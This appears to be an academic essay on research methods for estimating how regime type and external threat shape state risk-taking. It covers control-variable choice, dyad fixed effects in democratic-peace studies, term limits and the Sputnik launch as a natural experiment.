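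The idea builds on the "territorial peace" argument of the political scientist Douglas Gibler. He argues that contested borders create more serious and lasting threats than anything else, because people will fight for their homeland and a neighbour can reach it. A government with a contested border raises a large standing army and centralises power to pay for it. The army makes repression easier and weakens the ruler's opponents. Once neighbours settle their border, they need fewer soldiers, power can become less centralised, and both states have a better chance of becoming democratic. On this account, some of the peace between democracies comes from borders that were settled before the states became democratic.

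Kim extended the argument to military rule. To defend himself, a threatened ruler has to give the army money, autonomy and internal unity, but these also make it strong enough to remove him. He could protect himself from the army by promoting loyal officers over able ones or by splitting it into competing units, but both measures weaken it against the enemy. So threat should increase the likelihood of government by the officer corps as a body, the type Weeks calls a junta.

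The evidence for this step is fairly good. States with a territorial rivalry were about three times as likely to see a junta emerge the following year when rivalry was measured by past disputes, and about twice as likely when it was measured by leaders' perceptions. Rivalries over other matters made no clear difference. The estimates are based on about 50 new juntas.

Kim then compared who started disputes in about 850,000 directed dyad-years between 1946 and 2000. The table shows each regime's odds of starting a dispute relative to a democracy's, converted from his basic estimates.

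| | No control for rivalry | Territorial rivalry controlled | All rivalry controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Party regime | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Military strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Civilian personalist regime | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Without a control for rivalry, a junta's odds are 46% higher than a party regime's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Controlling for territorial rivalry reduces the gap to 26%, which chance could easily explain. The estimate reaches zero only when the model includes every kind of rivalry, although Kim describes the difference as having disappeared with the control for territorial rivalry.

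Juntas' higher rate of conflict does not appear in Kim's preferred models, which give each pair of states its own underlying rate of conflict. In these models, party regimes are slightly more belligerent than juntas even before any measure of rivalry is added. This fits Kim's account, since an old border quarrel would give a pair a high underlying rate, but it would equally fit an explanation based on any other lasting difference between the pairs.

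A more specific test supports him better. If contested territory produces both juntas and disputes, juntas should start unusually many disputes over territory but not over other issues. Kim left rivalry out of the model and found that a junta's odds of starting a territorial dispute were nearly three times a party regime's. For other disputes they were only 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. This result is also evidence against the suspicion that countries with weak restraints on violence tend both to fall under military rule and to leave their borders unsettled, because such countries should start more disputes of every kind.

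When Kim counts all kinds of disputes, civilian personalist regimes are the most belligerent type with or without a control for rivalry. In his basic models without that control, juntas have a higher estimated rate of territorial disputes than civilian personalist regimes, which stand out only in non-territorial disputes. Territorial threat is therefore unlikely to explain why civilian personalist regimes are more belligerent overall. The result is less clear for military strongmen, who are also personalist rulers, because controlling for all rivalry cuts their excess dispute rate relative to democracies from about 80% to about 10%.

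The interpretation of that drop depends on how Kim measures rivalry. One measure requires at least three past disputes over the same issues, so it partly contains the outcome that Kim wants to explain. The longer list of enduring rivals has a similar problem. When both of Kim's measures are in the model, a rivalry under the dispute-based measure multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 49, while a place on the perception-based list multiplies them by 1.5. Because the main analysis includes both, its table does not show how far the strongmen's excess would fall with the perception-based list alone.

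Kim also acknowledges treating rivalry as if regimes did not affect it. Military rulers may start rivalries to strengthen themselves at home, in which case controlling for rivalry would remove conflict that those rulers caused from the estimated effect of the regime.

### Personalist regimes and the bomb

In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) examined whether personalist regimes are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They rejected rivalry and past disputes as controls because regimes can affect both. Most earlier studies had found that regime type made little difference. Way and Weeks attributed this to researchers comparing democracies with all autocracies together and controlling for many variables that regimes themselves affect.

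Their theory starts from the dilemma about armies that Kim describes. A personalist ruler who fears a coup weakens his own forces. Saddam Hussein, for instance, restricted communication even between senior officers. Nuclear weapons offer such a ruler protection from foreign intervention, and they give the new power to scientists, who are less likely than generals to overthrow him. He also has no colleagues who can refuse to fund the weapons programme, as in North Korea, which kept funding its own in the early 1990s while people starved.

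Way and Weeks separate "good" from "bad" controls with an example from labour economics. A researcher who wants to know how much education raises earnings should not hold occupation constant, because education raises earnings partly by getting people into better-paid occupations. Family background is a good control because it comes before education and may affect both education and earnings. In their study, past disputes are a bad control, like occupation, because earlier research had found that personalist regimes start more of them. Way and Weeks therefore measured the security environment by counting the states with which a country shares a land border or a narrow stretch of sea, a number that a dictator can rarely change.

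The data run from 1946 to 2009 and use two independent lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of their state-years and other regimes in 2.1%. On the other list, the figures are 5.4% and 2.7%. The lists differ on some large cases, such as Libya, which is counted as pursuing nuclear weapons for 34 years on one and never on the other.

Way and Weeks then estimated four models on each list, adding controls for national capabilities and income per head, and a restriction to states with economies large enough to make a programme plausible. The smallest of the four estimates on the first list puts a personalist regime's odds of pursuit at 4.95 times those of other regimes, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 20. The other list gives larger estimates, up to 26 times, probably more because there have been so few programmes than because the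 effect is that large.

One objection is that personalist regimes may just be bad at building bombs. Libya's 34 years without success would then count as 34 years of pursuit, whereas a competent state would have finished sooner and left the data. Way and Weeks addressed this objection by analysing only the start of programmes. In any given year, a personalist regime that had not yet started a programme was between 2.4 and 3.2 times as likely to start one as another regime. There were only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list, and four of the eight estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect on starting a programme is therefore probably real but smaller and less certain than the effect on pursuit.

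All of these figures come from the 2012 draft. In the published version, *Making It Personal* (2014), Way and Weeks again concluded that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

In the draft, Way and Weeks also checked their choice of controls by replacing the border count with each of three lists of rivalries in turn, and then with involvement in disputes. If much of the effect of personalist rule operated through quarrels with other states, these controls should have reduced the estimates, but the estimates rose. On the first list of programmes, the odds for personalist regimes were about 11 times those of other regimes when the model included borders, and between 13 and 18 times when it included the alternatives.

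The rise is well within the margin of error, and each swap both removes the border count and adds the rivalry measure. The draft does not report a model with both. Still, the finding does not depend on the controls that Way and Weeks chose. Their objection to post-treatment controls is sound in principle but mattered little for their own conclusion.

### How much threat a border count captures

A good control must predate the regime and measure the threat. The border count meets the first requirement far better than the second. It ranks Austria, which has eight land borders, as more threatened than South Korea, which has one, even though South Korea pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

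The statistical results are also unstable. In the basic model of Way and Weeks, each additional border multiplies the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by 2.9, so five more neighbours would multiply them by more than 200. Adding income per head to the model lowers the figure to 1.2, which could be due to chance. Way and Weeks traced the change to missing income data, which removed many later years from the analysis. The estimated effect of a good threat measure should not depend so heavily on which years are in the sample. The same loss of data cut the estimate for personalist regimes roughly in half.

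Kim tests this more directly by including both borders and rivalries in an analysis of how many disputes each state starts. With the number of borders held constant, states with a rival on the perception-based list still started 57% more disputes than states without one. Controlling only for borders therefore does not account for this hostility.

Even a measure of threat that is usually right can leave most of the error in the estimated effect. In the invented example, the raw gap is 16.3 points, and a researcher who could observe each state's neighbourhood perfectly would find the correct total effect of 10 points. A researcher with only a proxy that classifies three neighbourhoods in four correctly would find a gap of 14.5 points among the states marked as dangerous and 15.4 among the rest. Controlling for the proxy therefore removes less than a third of the error.

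So the border count protects against one bias but does little about the other. The finding on nuclear weapons is more convincing because it also holds when the rivalry controls that Way and Weeks distrust are included.

### Opposite arrows

The disagreement over controls is a disagreement about the direction of one arrow:

```
Kim:             rivalry → regime → risk-taking
                 rivalry → risk-taking

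Way and Weeks:   regime → rivalry → risk-taking
                 regime → risk-taking
```

Rivalry is a confounder in Kim's diagram and a post-treatment variable in the other diagram. No regression can show which diagram is correct, because both imply that rivalry, regime and risk-taking will be correlated.

A rivalry can predate a regime or result from it. Pakistan's rivalry with India began in 1947, eleven years before the army took power, so military rule cannot have created it, and rivalry belongs in the model as a control. Uganda and Tanzania became enemies after Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971. Because Amin's regime brought about that rivalry, controlling for it would remove part of the regime's effect.

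Kim may be right about juntas, and Way and Weeks about personalist regimes. Kim's evidence that threat comes before the regime concerns juntas. He found no systematic tendency for personalist regimes to emerge from territorial rivalry, which supports Way and Weeks, since a factor that does not produce personalist rule cannot confound its effects. But that evidence is thin. Kim's estimate based on past disputes includes only 26 new civilian personalist regimes, and its 95% interval runs from less than half the usual odds to nearly three times those odds. The data therefore cannot rule out that territorial threat makes personalist rule much more common.

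The same doubt applies to the military strongmen, whose excess nearly vanished when Kim controlled for all rivalry. If they came to power in states that already had rivals, the control is correct and little regime effect remains. If, like Amin, they made rivals after taking power, the control removed part of their total effect and may also have biased the estimate of the regime effect itself, as in the invented example. Kim's civilian personalist regimes do not raise this problem, because their excess is about as large with the control as without it.

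Neither Kim's models nor Way and Weeks's main models include an interaction between regime and threat, so these results do not test the override claim.

### Why most explanations of proliferation predict poorly

Mark Bell (2016) raised a broader doubt about statistical work on nuclear weapons. Solingen and Malnight (2023) describe his methods and reply to him in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*. Bell used "extreme bounds" analysis, which re-estimates a variable's effect with different sets of controls to see whether it holds up. He also used cross-validation, which fits a model to some cases and tests its predictions on the rest, and random forests, which search for complicated patterns by repeatedly dividing the data. He found that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and that the models predicted new cases little better than an extremely simple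 one.

Solingen and Malnight accept most of this and add that experts already knew it. They agree with Bell that a weak correlation does not prove a cause absent, and they attribute much of the weakness to poor measures. Threats affect decisions only through leaders' perceptions, so a count of disputes or borders may miss what moved those leaders. Solingen argues that governments whose supporters want access to the world economy tend to give up nuclear weapons. Statistical studies usually measure this preference by the ratio of trade to national income, but South Korea's president Park Chung-hee turned his country towards the world economy in 1964, when it still traded very little.

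Solingen and Malnight object that most models add up the effects of separate variables and leave out interactions between them. They recommend combining statistics with close comparison of the few relevant cases, though they admit that secrecy damages the evidence available to every method.

Bell's results should lower confidence in any single estimate, including those for personalist regimes. But they are weaker evidence against a causal effect than they look, because a real cause of a rare event can be nearly useless for predicting it. Programmes start roughly once in every 500 state-years. If personalist rule tripled the risk from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, the best forecast for every state in every year would still be that no programme will start.

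Another weakness of extreme bounds analysis is that some of the combinations of controls it tries may include post-treatment variables. If the effect of a regime disappears when the model also contains the rivalries, alliances and military spending that the regime produced, the analysis will classify the regime as a fragile explanation. A result that holds in every model is reassuring, but if it fails in some, researchers need to examine which controls made it fail.

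### A procedure

The researcher should first draw the diagram, with an arrow for each cause that theory or evidence makes plausible, and state whether the aim is to estimate the total effect or the regime effect. To estimate the total effect, the model should control for things that influence both the regime and the outcome and that the regime does not influence. To estimate the regime effect, it should also control for the pressure itself and anything that causes both the pressure and the outcome. In the invented example, this meant controlling for the neighbourhood as well as the rivalry.

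The next step is to date each variable. "Rivalry" in a data set may refer to a conflict older than the regime or to one that the present leader began last year. A researcher can control for rivalries that existed in the last year before the regime took power and treat later ones as possible results of the regime. This would separate Pakistan from Uganda. It works less well for a state like North Korea, whose regime is as old as the state, and the pre-regime measure becomes outdated if a neighbour later becomes dangerous for reasons unrelated to the regime.

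Dating control variables can also expose problems in ones that seem harmless. Way and Weeks control for the number of years since a state last pursued nuclear weapons, a standard way to handle repeated observations of the same state. When one regime has been in power throughout those years, the number depends partly on that regime's own earlier decisions.

Timing also matters when controlling for a leader's background. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000 and found that former rebels were much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In a model that included both rebel experience and personalist rule, the odds of pursuit were 2.9 times as high for personalist regimes as for others, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.3. Leaders such as Mao were rebels before they founded their regimes, so their rebel experience may be a confounder. But an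 established personalist regime may select leaders with a taste for risk, in which case their background is partly a result of the regime.

The last step is to report the estimates with each measure of threat as the control. Fuhrmann and Horowitz did this for rebel experience. When they controlled for borders, former rebels had about 8.1 times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons. When they controlled for disputes and rivalry instead, the figure was 5.6. The second estimate should be lower if rebels provoke some of the conflicts that make a bomb attractive, but the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. The association is large with either control, so a reader can accept that it exists without settling the direction of causation.

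A full report on how personalist regimes affect risk-taking would give four estimates: one with no measure of threat, one with a measure that predates the regime, one with current rivalry, and one with both measures. The true effect may lie outside the range of these estimates, since all the measures may be poor. If the four estimates agree, the choice of control matters little. If the estimate shrinks sharply only when the model includes current rivalry, the researcher has to find out, state by state, whether the rivalry or the regime came first.

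## Following the same states as threats and institutions change

A researcher who compares Pakistan with Portugal has to measure everything that makes one neighbourhood more dangerous than the other. Comparing Pakistan in 1957 with Pakistan in 1959, before and after the army took power, requires less of this measurement because the border with India and the memory of partition were the same in both years. If Pakistan behaved differently afterwards, geography cannot be the reason, though many other things could be.

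Researchers can make such within-unit comparisons by following a state whose regime stays the same while the threat to it changes, like the United States before and after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. China, where AI policy has tightened and loosened under one ruling party, is another example. Researchers can also follow a state whose regime changes while the threat stays roughly constant, like Pakistan.

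The earlier formula shows what each comparison can test. Give every state i its own baseline aᵢ, which stands for everything permanent about it:

risk = aᵢ + bP + cR + dPR

Subtracting a state's risk in one year from its risk in another cancels aᵢ. If only the threat rises, the difference is b + dR, the effect of pressure on a state with that regime. If only the regime changes, the difference is c + dP, the regime effect at that level of pressure.

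In the first worked example, a rise in threat adds 30 points to a democracy's risk and 15 to a personalist regime's. The difference between these responses gives the interaction, d = −15, but it cannot test the override claim, because measuring only the change in each state's risk removes both c and the baseline. A personalist regime whose risk rose by 15 points could have started 20 or 60 points above the democracy. Testing the override claim within states therefore requires states whose regimes changed while the threat was high.

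Political scientists usually make these comparisons for many states or pairs at once with *fixed effects*, a statistical method that compares each unit only with itself over time. It removes the effects of geography, culture and permanent enmity, even if no one has measured them, but not the effects of whatever changed at the same time as the regime. Argentina's military junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war to Britain and gave way to an elected government in 1983. Argentina has not attacked the islands since. Elections may explain this, but so may the defeat and the larger British garrison that followed it.

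Comparing states that changed regime with states that did not can help to remove the effect of changes common to both. Suppose the yearly rate of disputes falls from 30% to 18% in a state that becomes a democracy, and from 25% to 20% in similar states that remain autocracies. Subtracting the autocracies' 5-point fall from the new democracy's 12-point fall leaves a 7-point fall as the estimated effect of democracy. This estimate is correct only if the new democracy would have followed the same trend as the autocracies had it remained one.

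### The fixed-effects dispute of 2001

Most statistical studies of regimes and war had pooled all pairs of states, which assumes that pairs with the same measured characteristics are equally likely to fight. In *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, King (2001) questions this assumption because, even with the usual controls, most people would expect Iran and Iraq to fight more than the United States and Mexico.

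In *Dirty Pool*, Green, Kim and Yoon (2001) re-estimated a standard model of disputes between 1951 and 1992 with fixed effects, which give each pair of states a separate baseline. King calculated from the results how much the probability of a dispute multiplies when democracy falls from 5 to −5 on the Polity scale. It multiplies by 1.8 in the pooled model but by 1.0 with fixed effects, which means democracy makes no difference in that model.

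Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, called this conclusion "simply nonsense". Of the 3,078 pairs in the data, 2,877 never had a dispute. The logistic model fits such a pair best when its baseline is as low as possible, which brings the predicted probability of a dispute down to zero in every year. The pair's level of democracy cannot improve that prediction, so the pair has no influence on the estimate. This excludes over 93% of the pairs, including every pair of democracies that has always been at peace.

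Beck and Katz compare this to a study of a gene and a cancer. Suppose 90% of people without the gene stay healthy, but only 50% of people with it do. If the researcher gives each person a separate baseline, all the healthy people drop out of the analysis, and the gene may look harmless among the remaining patients.

The analogy is imperfect because a person's genes do not change, so a within-person comparison could not estimate the gene's effect even if everybody fell ill. Some states do change regime, but Beck and Katz argue that democracy changes so slowly that the baselines absorb most of its variation, and the estimate depends on the little that remains.

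### What three pairs contribute

An invented data set of three pairs, each observed for 20 years, shows what the method discards.

| | Years not jointly democratic | Disputes in those years | Years jointly democratic | Disputes in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Pair B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pair C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All pairs | 20 | 4 | 40 | 2 |

The pooled rates are 20% without joint democracy and 5% with it, a ratio of four. A logistic model with fixed effects uses only Pair A and discards the other 40 of the 60 observations. Pair A's rates are 40% without joint democracy and 20% with it, a ratio of two. Pair C drops out of any within-unit comparison because its regimes never changed. The logistic model also drops Pair B, whose regimes did change, because it had no disputes whose timing could be compared with that change.

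Some researchers switch to a linear model because it keeps pairs like Pair B in the analysis. Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, showed that such a model treats the effect in these pairs as exactly zero. In the example, disputes fall by 20 percentage points under joint democracy in Pair A and don't change in Pair B, so the linear model estimates the average, a 10-point reduction. The data can't show whether the zero is right, because joint democracy may have had no effect on Pair B, or it may have reduced a risk that was already too small to produce a dispute in 20 years.

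Cook, Hays and Franzese (2018) argue in *Fixed effects in rare events data* that dropping pairs like B does not bias the model's coefficient but exaggerates the baseline risk. Pair A has disputes in 30% of its years, compared with 10% for all three pairs together. A researcher who applied Pair A's 20-point reduction to every pair would overstate the benefit of democracy. Cook and colleagues propose a penalised model that gives peaceful pairs a low but nonzero baseline risk. This assumes that every pair would fight if observed for long enough, which is hard to believe of Bolivia and Nepal.

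The two sides disagree most about pairs like C. Beck and Katz count the peace between permanent democracies as evidence that democracy promotes peace, since democracy is the only theoretical explanation available. Green and colleagues reply that nobody knows how peaceful those pairs would have been under other regimes. Their objection is sound, but as Beck and Katz point out, it applies to every comparison between different countries.

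### A longer period and a verdict on both sides

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Clear and Clean*, tried to show that democracy mattered even with fixed effects, which they did not recommend. They blamed the short period, 1951 to 1992, in which disputes and democracy varied little within pairs, and extended the data back to the 1880s. The table gives the relative risks King calculated from both studies and the results for shorter periods that he produced with Langche Zeng.

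| Period | Without fixed effects | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1992 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1885–1992 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1951–1965 | | 0.9 |
| 1965–1985 | | 0.8 |
| 1985–1992 | | 6.0 |

Over the longer period, a fall in democracy raises the probability of a dispute by 40% even with fixed effects. King notes that using this period requires a stronger assumption that the same model applies to the 1880s and the 1980s. The results for shorter periods make that assumption hard to accept. Either the effect of democracy changed greatly at the end of the Cold War, or estimates from so few pairs are unstable. King gives no margins of error that would help to decide between these explanations.

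King thought Green and colleagues had found a serious problem but had not solved it. Only 198 pairs in their data had any disputes, and 116 of those had just one. When a pair spends half of the period under joint democracy and has a single dispute, the chance that the dispute falls in the democratic half is 1 in 2 if democracy has no effect and 1 in 3 if it halves the risk. A researcher would need about 70 such pairs to distinguish these possibilities by the usual standards, and a pair whose regimes hardly changed provides much less information.

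King also doubted the pooled estimate. Pairs with a history of animosity probably fight more and are less democratic, so omitting animosity makes democracy look more pacifying than it is. He mainly advised finding better measures of what makes pairs differ. The relative risk of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that regimes do not matter, and 1.8 is probably too high.

### Voters who want a hawk

These estimates give democracy a single effect, but elections may restrain a leader in quiet times and push him towards force in dangerous ones. In a model by the economists Sandeep Baliga, David Lucca and Tomas Sjöström, voters want a dovish leader when they feel safe, because a hawk might start an unnecessary war, and a hawk when they feel threatened. A leader in a full democracy can therefore lose office by attacking a harmless country or by failing to stand up to a hostile one. In a limited democracy,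 a leader can lose office only by looking weak, and a dictator can't lose office for either reason.

Simple invented numbers show why limited democracies should be the most aggressive. Let each political mistake cost a leader 3 points, and let h be the probability that the rival is hostile. Restraint then has an expected political cost of 3h in both kinds of democracy, while attacking costs 3(1 − h) in a full democracy and nothing in a limited one. Subtracting the cost of attacking from the cost of restraint gives the political incentive to attack:

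| | Formula | h = 0.2 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy | 6h − 3 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Limited democracy | 3h | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dictatorship | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limited democracy has the strongest incentive at both levels of threat. The full democracy is the most cautious of the three when h is 0.2, but its incentive rises fastest with threat, so it is more aggressive than the dictatorship when h is 0.8. Threat therefore interacts with regime type but does not override it, because the full democracy and the dictatorship have equal incentives at h = 0.5 and differ in the opposite direction above that.

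Limited democracies are also the most aggressive type in Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström's estimates with dyad fixed effects. Permanent enmity between particular pairs of states therefore cannot explain the pattern, though a crisis that both weakened a country's institutions and provoked disputes still could. Their result also complicates the 2001 debate. If risk is highest in the middle of the democracy scale, comparing scores of 5 and −5 can show almost no difference and miss the higher risk between them.

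### Presidents who cannot run again

Term limits change a leader's accountability without changing the rest of the regime. When a president limited to two terms wins re-election, the country keeps the same constitution, neighbours and usually army, but the president no longer has to win another election.

*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) uses data on disputes from 1816 to 2001 to compare pairs of states with different kinds of leader.

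| Pair of states | Probability of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first term | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader barred from re-election | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

When a leader cannot run again, the probability of conflict between two democracies is more than twice as high as when a leader is in a first term, and statistically indistinguishable from that for two autocracies. This suggests that the prospect of re-election accounts for much of the peace between democracies, since shared culture or values should not disappear when a president enters a final term.

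To explain the pattern, Conconi and colleagues model two states that each do better at peace than at war but could gain from a surprise attack. Leaders bear only part of the harm from war. Suppose an attack gains the leader 20 points this year, after which the rival fights back and he loses 10 points in every later year. If he values each year at 60% of the year before, the later losses are worth 15 points today, less than his gain, so he attacks. If voters would also remove him, and holding office is worth another 10 points to him, the total loss is 25 and he keeps the peace. An autocrat or a president in his last term doesn't face this added loss, so he attacks. One such leader is enough to end the peace, which is why the threat of removal by voters keeps the peace between two democracies but often fails to do so between a democracy and an autocracy.

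The table's estimates adjust for the year and for measured features of each pair, such as distance and alliances, but do not include dyad fixed effects, so they mix comparisons within pairs with comparisons between pairs. The group barred from re-election also includes leaders who may serve only one term, such as Mexico's presidents, and so never face re-election. Even within one country, second-term presidents have more experience than first-term presidents and have won twice. Their rivals may also behave differently. A 2012 study by Haynes, which Conconi and colleagues summarise, found that targets were more likely to resist threats from presidents who could not run again.

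In *War and the Re-election Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2012) used directed dyads to study 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000. They found that a final term raised a leader's likelihood of starting a conflict by more than 50%. Excluding autocracies and democracies without term limits makes the leaders they compared more alike, but they acknowledge that countries do not adopt term limits at random.

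They also found that recessions made conflict more likely, but only when the leader could still run again. Leaders who need votes may use a foreign quarrel to distract the public from a weak economy. Accountability therefore restrains leaders in ordinary years but can encourage risk when they are in trouble at home. Truman's political difficulties, for example, may have pushed him to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

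### Changes in the mix of regimes

A state's institutions and its immediate rival can stay the same while the rest of the world changes. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) argue in *Permanent Friends?* that democracies cooperated when they were few and surrounded by powerful autocracies. They argue that as democracy spread, this common threat declined and the differences among democracies became more important.

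They illustrate the argument with a computer simulation in which states differ in a regime label and in one other characteristic, such as economic policy. States tend to attack those unlike themselves, but they give less weight to the regime label as their own type becomes more common. When between 3% and 46% of simulated states are democracies, roughly the historical range, pairs of democracies fight in 0.57% of interactions, pairs of autocracies in 0.83% and mixed pairs in 3.7%. Over the full range from no democracies to all democracies, the rates for pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies are almost identical. The simulation includes no elections or legislatures, so a democratic peace can appear in it without any institutional restraint on leaders.

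Gartzke and Weisiger then analysed about 635,000 dyad-years between 1816 and 2000. Their coefficients imply that when 3% of states were democracies, the odds of a dispute were about 11 times as high between a full democracy and a full autocracy as between two full autocracies. When 46% of states were democracies, the odds were only 1.2 times as high. They report that the probability of a dispute between two democracies almost tripled as the share of democracies rose over this range. Their printed coefficients imply that it roughly doubled, though a tripling is within the margin of error. Even at its highest, the probability was only about 0.06% a year.

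This claim partly contradicts the override claim. Gartzke and Weisiger expect the difference between regimes to be largest when autocracies threaten democracies most, whereas an override would make that difference disappear under such pressure.

Their results were generally weaker with dyad fixed effects, but the main relationships persisted. The share of democracies has only one value for the whole world each year, so the 635,000 dyad-years contain at most 185 values of the variable that is supposed to change the regime effect. Fixed effects cannot solve this problem. Nuclear weapons, trade and the number of states also changed over those two centuries, and any of them could have altered how regimes behave towards each other. Adding a time trend left the interaction significant, but few of these changes were linear.

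Dafoe, Oneal and Russett (2013) replied in *The Democratic Peace*. According to the summary *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, they corrected data errors and tests that did not address the question directly, and reached the opposite conclusion, that peace between democracies had grown stronger as democracies became a larger share of the world's states. Hensel, Goertz and Diehl similarly found that the effect of joint democracy within rivalries strengthened over time.

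In *War on Democratic Peace*, Ray (2013) objected to controlling for how similar two regimes are. Two full democracies are similar by definition, so the control absorbs part of what joint democracy would otherwise explain. He also doubted that shared autocracy could pacify as much as shared democracy, because autocracies differ so much. These objections leave Gartzke and Weisiger's claim of a decline poorly supported, but the opposite claim also deserves caution because a change in specification can reverse the trend.

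### Few transitions, reverse causes and slow responses

Within-unit comparisons require changes in threat or institutions, and the most useful changes are rare. Suppose 30 pairs change regime under high threat, and each is observed for ten years before and ten years after. If the chance of a dispute is 4% a year throughout, there will be about 12 disputes before the changes and 12 after. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.45 to 2.2, so the data are compatible with a regime effect that either halves or doubles the risk. Researchers should therefore report how many units changed regime and how many of those had disputes.

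Threat may also cause the change of regime. Suppose a state's dispute rate is normally 10% a year but rises to 30% during a three-year crisis. The army takes power at the end of the crisis, and the rate returns to 10%. Comparing the three years before the coup with the three years after it would wrongly attribute the drop of 20 percentage points to military rule. Examining each year separately can reveal the error, because the rate rose well before the coup.

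Settling a border can similarly bias estimates in favour of democracy. Fixed effects control for a border's permanent features but not for its settlement, so if the territorial peace argument is right, the estimated effect of democracy includes peace that the settlement brought. In *Contiguous States, Stable Borders and the Peace between Democracies*, Gibler finds that joint democracy no longer significantly predicts conflict between neighbours once the model includes stable borders.

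Governments also respond at different speeds, so the estimate can depend on which action the researcher counts. Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet atomic test, but the United States did not test a full thermonuclear device until November 1952. A researcher who counts decisions would find a quick response to the threat, while one who counts weapons tests might miss the response unless the study allowed for a delay of three years.

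New institutions can take even longer to affect behaviour, because a first election does not immediately create independent courts or a legislature that can stop a president. Suppose democracy reduces risk by 2 points in its first year, 4 in its second and so on, up to 20 in its tenth. The average reduction would be 4 points in a study of the first three years and 11 in a study of all ten. But rivals, leaders and weapons change over ten years too, so researchers also look for sudden shocks that governments must answer quickly.

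## Rival breakthroughs and other sudden shocks as natural experiments

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The United States still had the same constitution, neighbours and president, but many Americans now believed that their main rival was ahead of them in rocketry. Slow changes in institutions and technology, which complicate any comparison over ten years, cannot explain how US behaviour changed in the weeks after the launch.

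A rival's breakthrough or other sudden shock is a *natural experiment* if it changes a cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome and outside the researcher's control. A breakthrough qualifies only if it surprises decision-makers, because a government that expects it may react in advance. It must also change the pressure on the state and little else, and researchers need records of the outcome from before and after. Candidates include the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and, in the AI race, the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's models.

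### What a shock can measure

If we estimate a shock's effect by subtracting the outcome before it from the outcome after it, we include the effects of everything else that changed in between. Douglass (1999), in *The Cold War, Technology and the American University*, reports that federal research contracts with universities grew from $169 million in 1955 to $229 million by early 1957. At the same rate of growth, they would have reached about $310 million two years later even if the Soviet Union had not launched Sputnik.

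As in the earlier example of a new democracy, researchers can remove such trends by subtracting the change in a comparison group, which here is the states that the shock did not reach. This is a *difference-in-differences* design. If the shock hits several kinds of regime, researchers can do this separately for each kind. The invented figures in the table below are the percentage of occasions on which states take the risky option.

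| | Before | After | Change | Change due to the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies, exposed | 10% | 42% | +32 | 30 |
| Democracies, not exposed | 10% | 12% | +2 | |
| Personalist regimes, exposed | 30% | 49% | +19 | 15 |
| Personalist regimes, not exposed | 30% | 34% | +4 | |

The effects of 30 and 15 points, and the interaction of −15, are the same as in the first worked example. A researcher who studied only the democracies would learn that pressure matters, but not whether every government reacts to it or only elected ones do, because the effect would be 30 points in either case. A shock that affects several regimes therefore tests more than a shock that affects only one.

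Even the larger design has two limits. First, states' regimes are not randomly assigned, though the timing of the shock may be accidental. If the democracies are also richer, the interaction may reflect what they can afford. Second, like other comparisons of changes in risk, this design cannot test the override claim by itself. That test requires an accident that changes who governs while the pressure from rivals stays the same.

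### How surprising Sputnik was

Sputnik surprised the American public far more than it surprised the president. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article for the CIA's own journal, Ryan and Keeley reconstruct the earlier warnings from declassified files. In December 1955 the American intelligence agencies judged in a formal National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958. In a second estimate, in March 1957, they concluded that it could do so that year. In May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed President Dwight Eisenhower on spy-plane evidence of activity at a second Soviet missile site.

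The CIA never had a date for the Soviet satellite launch. On 5 July Dulles wrote that the evidence was too thin even to put a probability on the timing, and a CIA report on 30 September gave the impression that no launch was near. According to the CIA's introduction to the released documents, its analysts called a launch imminent in June 1957, but the reports that Ryan and Keeley describe from that month were more hedged. They also quote an admission in a 1958 internal review that analysts had said the Soviets *could* launch a satellite but had not predicted that they would. Their article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an obvious interest in showing that there was no intelligence failure, but admissions like these run against that interest and are probably reliable.

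The shock therefore came at different times for different people. Eisenhower's staff secretary remembered him saying that a Soviet satellite was "not anything I haven't been worrying about for three years or more". Eisenhower was worried about the missile behind the satellite, and the Soviet news agency had announced a successful intercontinental missile flight in August, less than six weeks before Sputnik. Voters and most members of Congress had not received the secret warnings, so to them the threat seemed to jump overnight. This makes October 1957 a reasonable natural experiment for studying American public opinion, but a poor one for studying the president.

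Anticipation also biases the "before" measurement. Eisenhower had given ballistic missiles priority over satellites before Sputnik, so part of his response to Soviet rocketry came before the shock. If a government raises its effort by 20 points in expectation of a breakthrough and by 10 more afterwards, a before-and-after comparison measures only the 10-point increase.

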